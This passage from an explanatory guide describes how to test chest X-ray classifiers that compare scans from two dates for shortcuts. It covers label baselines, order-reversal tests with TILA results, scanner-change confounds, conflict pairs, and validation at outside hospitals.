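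Normal scans can also reveal the label. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of written reasoning about chest X-rays, describes 85,534 findings as stable, 9,562 as worsened and 7,691 as improved. These categories can overlap, so the counts don't give an exact baseline. For "no finding", the counts are 23,070 stable, 139 worsened and 70 improved. A classifier that recognized the later scan as normal could answer "stable" and nearly always be right.

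The severity of the disease in the later scan is also a clue, because a severe case has more often got worse than better. The tester should therefore train one model on only the later scans and another on only the earlier scans, and report both scores beside the full classifier's. *Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (Mussa, Tak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of classifiers and other models that use scans from several dates. Only about half of the studies compared the model with a one-scan version. The model with several scans did better in every study that made the comparison, but researchers may be less likely to publish it when the extra scans don't help.

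How much the earlier scan helps also matters. Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays*, had models pick a written report to match an X-ray, then measured how well its words about change, such as "improved", agreed with those in the true report. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model BioViL-T scored 3.5 with one image and 12.1 with two, while ALTA scored 9.0 with one and 11.6 with two. Both models matched few of these words, and the earlier scan added little to ALTA's score.

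To check whether the classifier relies only on the later scan, the tester can use patients with three scans in which a finding was mild, moderate and severe, in any order. The tester presents the moderate scan as the later one in two inputs. The correct answer is "worse" when the earlier scan is the mild one and "improved" when it is the severe one. A classifier that uses only the later scan can't get both inputs in this matched pair right.

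### Reversing the scans

If a classifier compares two scans in the right order, swapping them should turn "worse" into "improved" and "new" into "resolved", and leave "stable" unchanged. Ko and colleagues ran this test on *MS-CXR-T*, a set of 1,326 labels that each mark one of five findings as improving, stable or worsening. They averaged accuracy over these three classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%.

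They also developed TILA, a training method that reverses each pair and penalises the classifier if its probabilities for "improved" and "worsened" don't swap. The table shows results for BioViL-T after training on labelled pairs, with and without TILA. The outside hospital's X-rays weren't used in training.

| Classifier | Test set | Normal order (%) | Reversed (%) | Right in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
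| BioViL-T | MS-CXR-T | 60.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 |
| BioViL-T with TILA | MS-CXR-T | 64.1 | 63.7 | 57.4 |
| BioViL-T | Outside hospital | 55.6 | 49.2 | 30.7 |
| BioViL-T with TILA | Outside hospital | 66.1 | 61.2 | 54.6 |
| Always "stable" | Either | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

At the outside hospital, the ordinary BioViL-T was right in both orders less often than a classifier that always answers "stable". Testing BioViL-T only in the normal order, where it scored 55.6%, would not have revealed this.

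TILA's high scores on reversed pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier was trained on reversed pairs. The rise of more than ten points on pairs in the normal order at the outside hospital is more persuasive. Ko and colleagues had to train the classifier normally for a while before introducing reversed pairs. When they introduced them too early, the classifier could settle on answering "stable" for most pairs, which is an easy way to give consistent answers in both orders.

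Reversing the order of an image pair doesn't suit every finding. Fluid around the lung can increase or decrease, so a reversed pair is still plausible. Surgery and scarring are permanent, so a classifier may reasonably do badly on a reversed pair that no patient could produce. Ko and colleagues accept this limit and treat accuracy in the normal order as the clinically relevant score.

A classifier can pass the reversal test without comparing the disease in the two scans. For example, it might answer "worse" whenever the later scan looks severe and "improved" whenever it looks mild. For a patient who went from mild to severe, it would be right in both orders without using the scan presented as the earlier one.

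Equipment can have the same effect. A patient who deteriorates may be scanned first on the fixed scanner in the radiology department and later on a portable one at the bedside. A classifier could predict "worse" when the scanner changes from fixed to portable, "improved" when it changes from portable to fixed, and "stable" otherwise. Reversing the order of the scans also reverses the change in equipment, so this classifier swaps "worse" and "improved" as it should.

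To expose the equipment rule, the tester needs conflict pairs, such as two scans of a patient who improved but whose later scan came from the portable machine. Pairs from a single machine should also cover all the labels, because the rule would classify every such pair as "stable".

### A test plan

The tests for two scans work best together because each fails to detect some of the wrong rules a classifier might follow. The table shows what a classifier would do if it followed one of these rules completely.

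| Rule the classifier follows | Result of the reversal test | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Always "stable" | Consistent answers | Accuracy for each label |
| Severity of the later scan | Can pass | Same later scan with two different earlier ones |
| Change of scanner | Can pass | Conflict pairs of scanner and disease |
| Amount of change, ignoring direction | Fails on changed pairs | The reversal test |

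Before testing the classifier, the tester should list the sites, departments, scanners and treatments in the data and count the labels for each. If disease rates differ between sites, a rule that ranks patients by site alone gives a baseline for the pooled score. For pairs of scans, the tester should count the labels for each combination of earlier and later scanner.

The classifier then needs testing at outside hospitals. Only 24% of the studies that Mussa and colleagues reviewed included outside data. Testing at several hospitals is preferable because results at one may not hold at another. When Ko and colleagues trained BioViL-T to detect whether anything had changed between two scans, its AUROC was 0.734 at one outside hospital and 0.565 on another outside collection. With TILA, the scores were 0.765 and 0.702.

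The tester should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each site and scanner, using a cut-off fixed in advance. Zech and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each test set, which a hospital can't do until it has enough labelled cases of its own. Their networks' probabilities also matched disease rates at other hospitals poorly, so a cut-off chosen at one hospital could miss many cases or flag nearly everyone at another.

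All scans of one patient belong in the same split, and it is safest to count each patient as one independent case. The part of *CheXTemporal* annotated by radiologists has 1,787 examples but only 197 patients, too few for precise claims about rare findings at particular sites.

When a classifier compares images taken at different times, the tester also has to check that it recognises the finding. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) describes a test with 663 questions about progression and 3,315 yes-or-no questions about which finding the X-rays show. A model that fails the yes-or-no questions probably has a perception problem. Several radiologists should label each pair of images, because they often disagree about small changes. The tester can then report the unanimous cases separately.

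These tests look for shortcuts and may not match what a medical regulator requires, so a developer has to check the current rules in each country where it plans to sell the classifier. A hospital should repeat the tests on images from its own patients before relying on the classifier, and again when it replaces a scanner or changes how it stores images.
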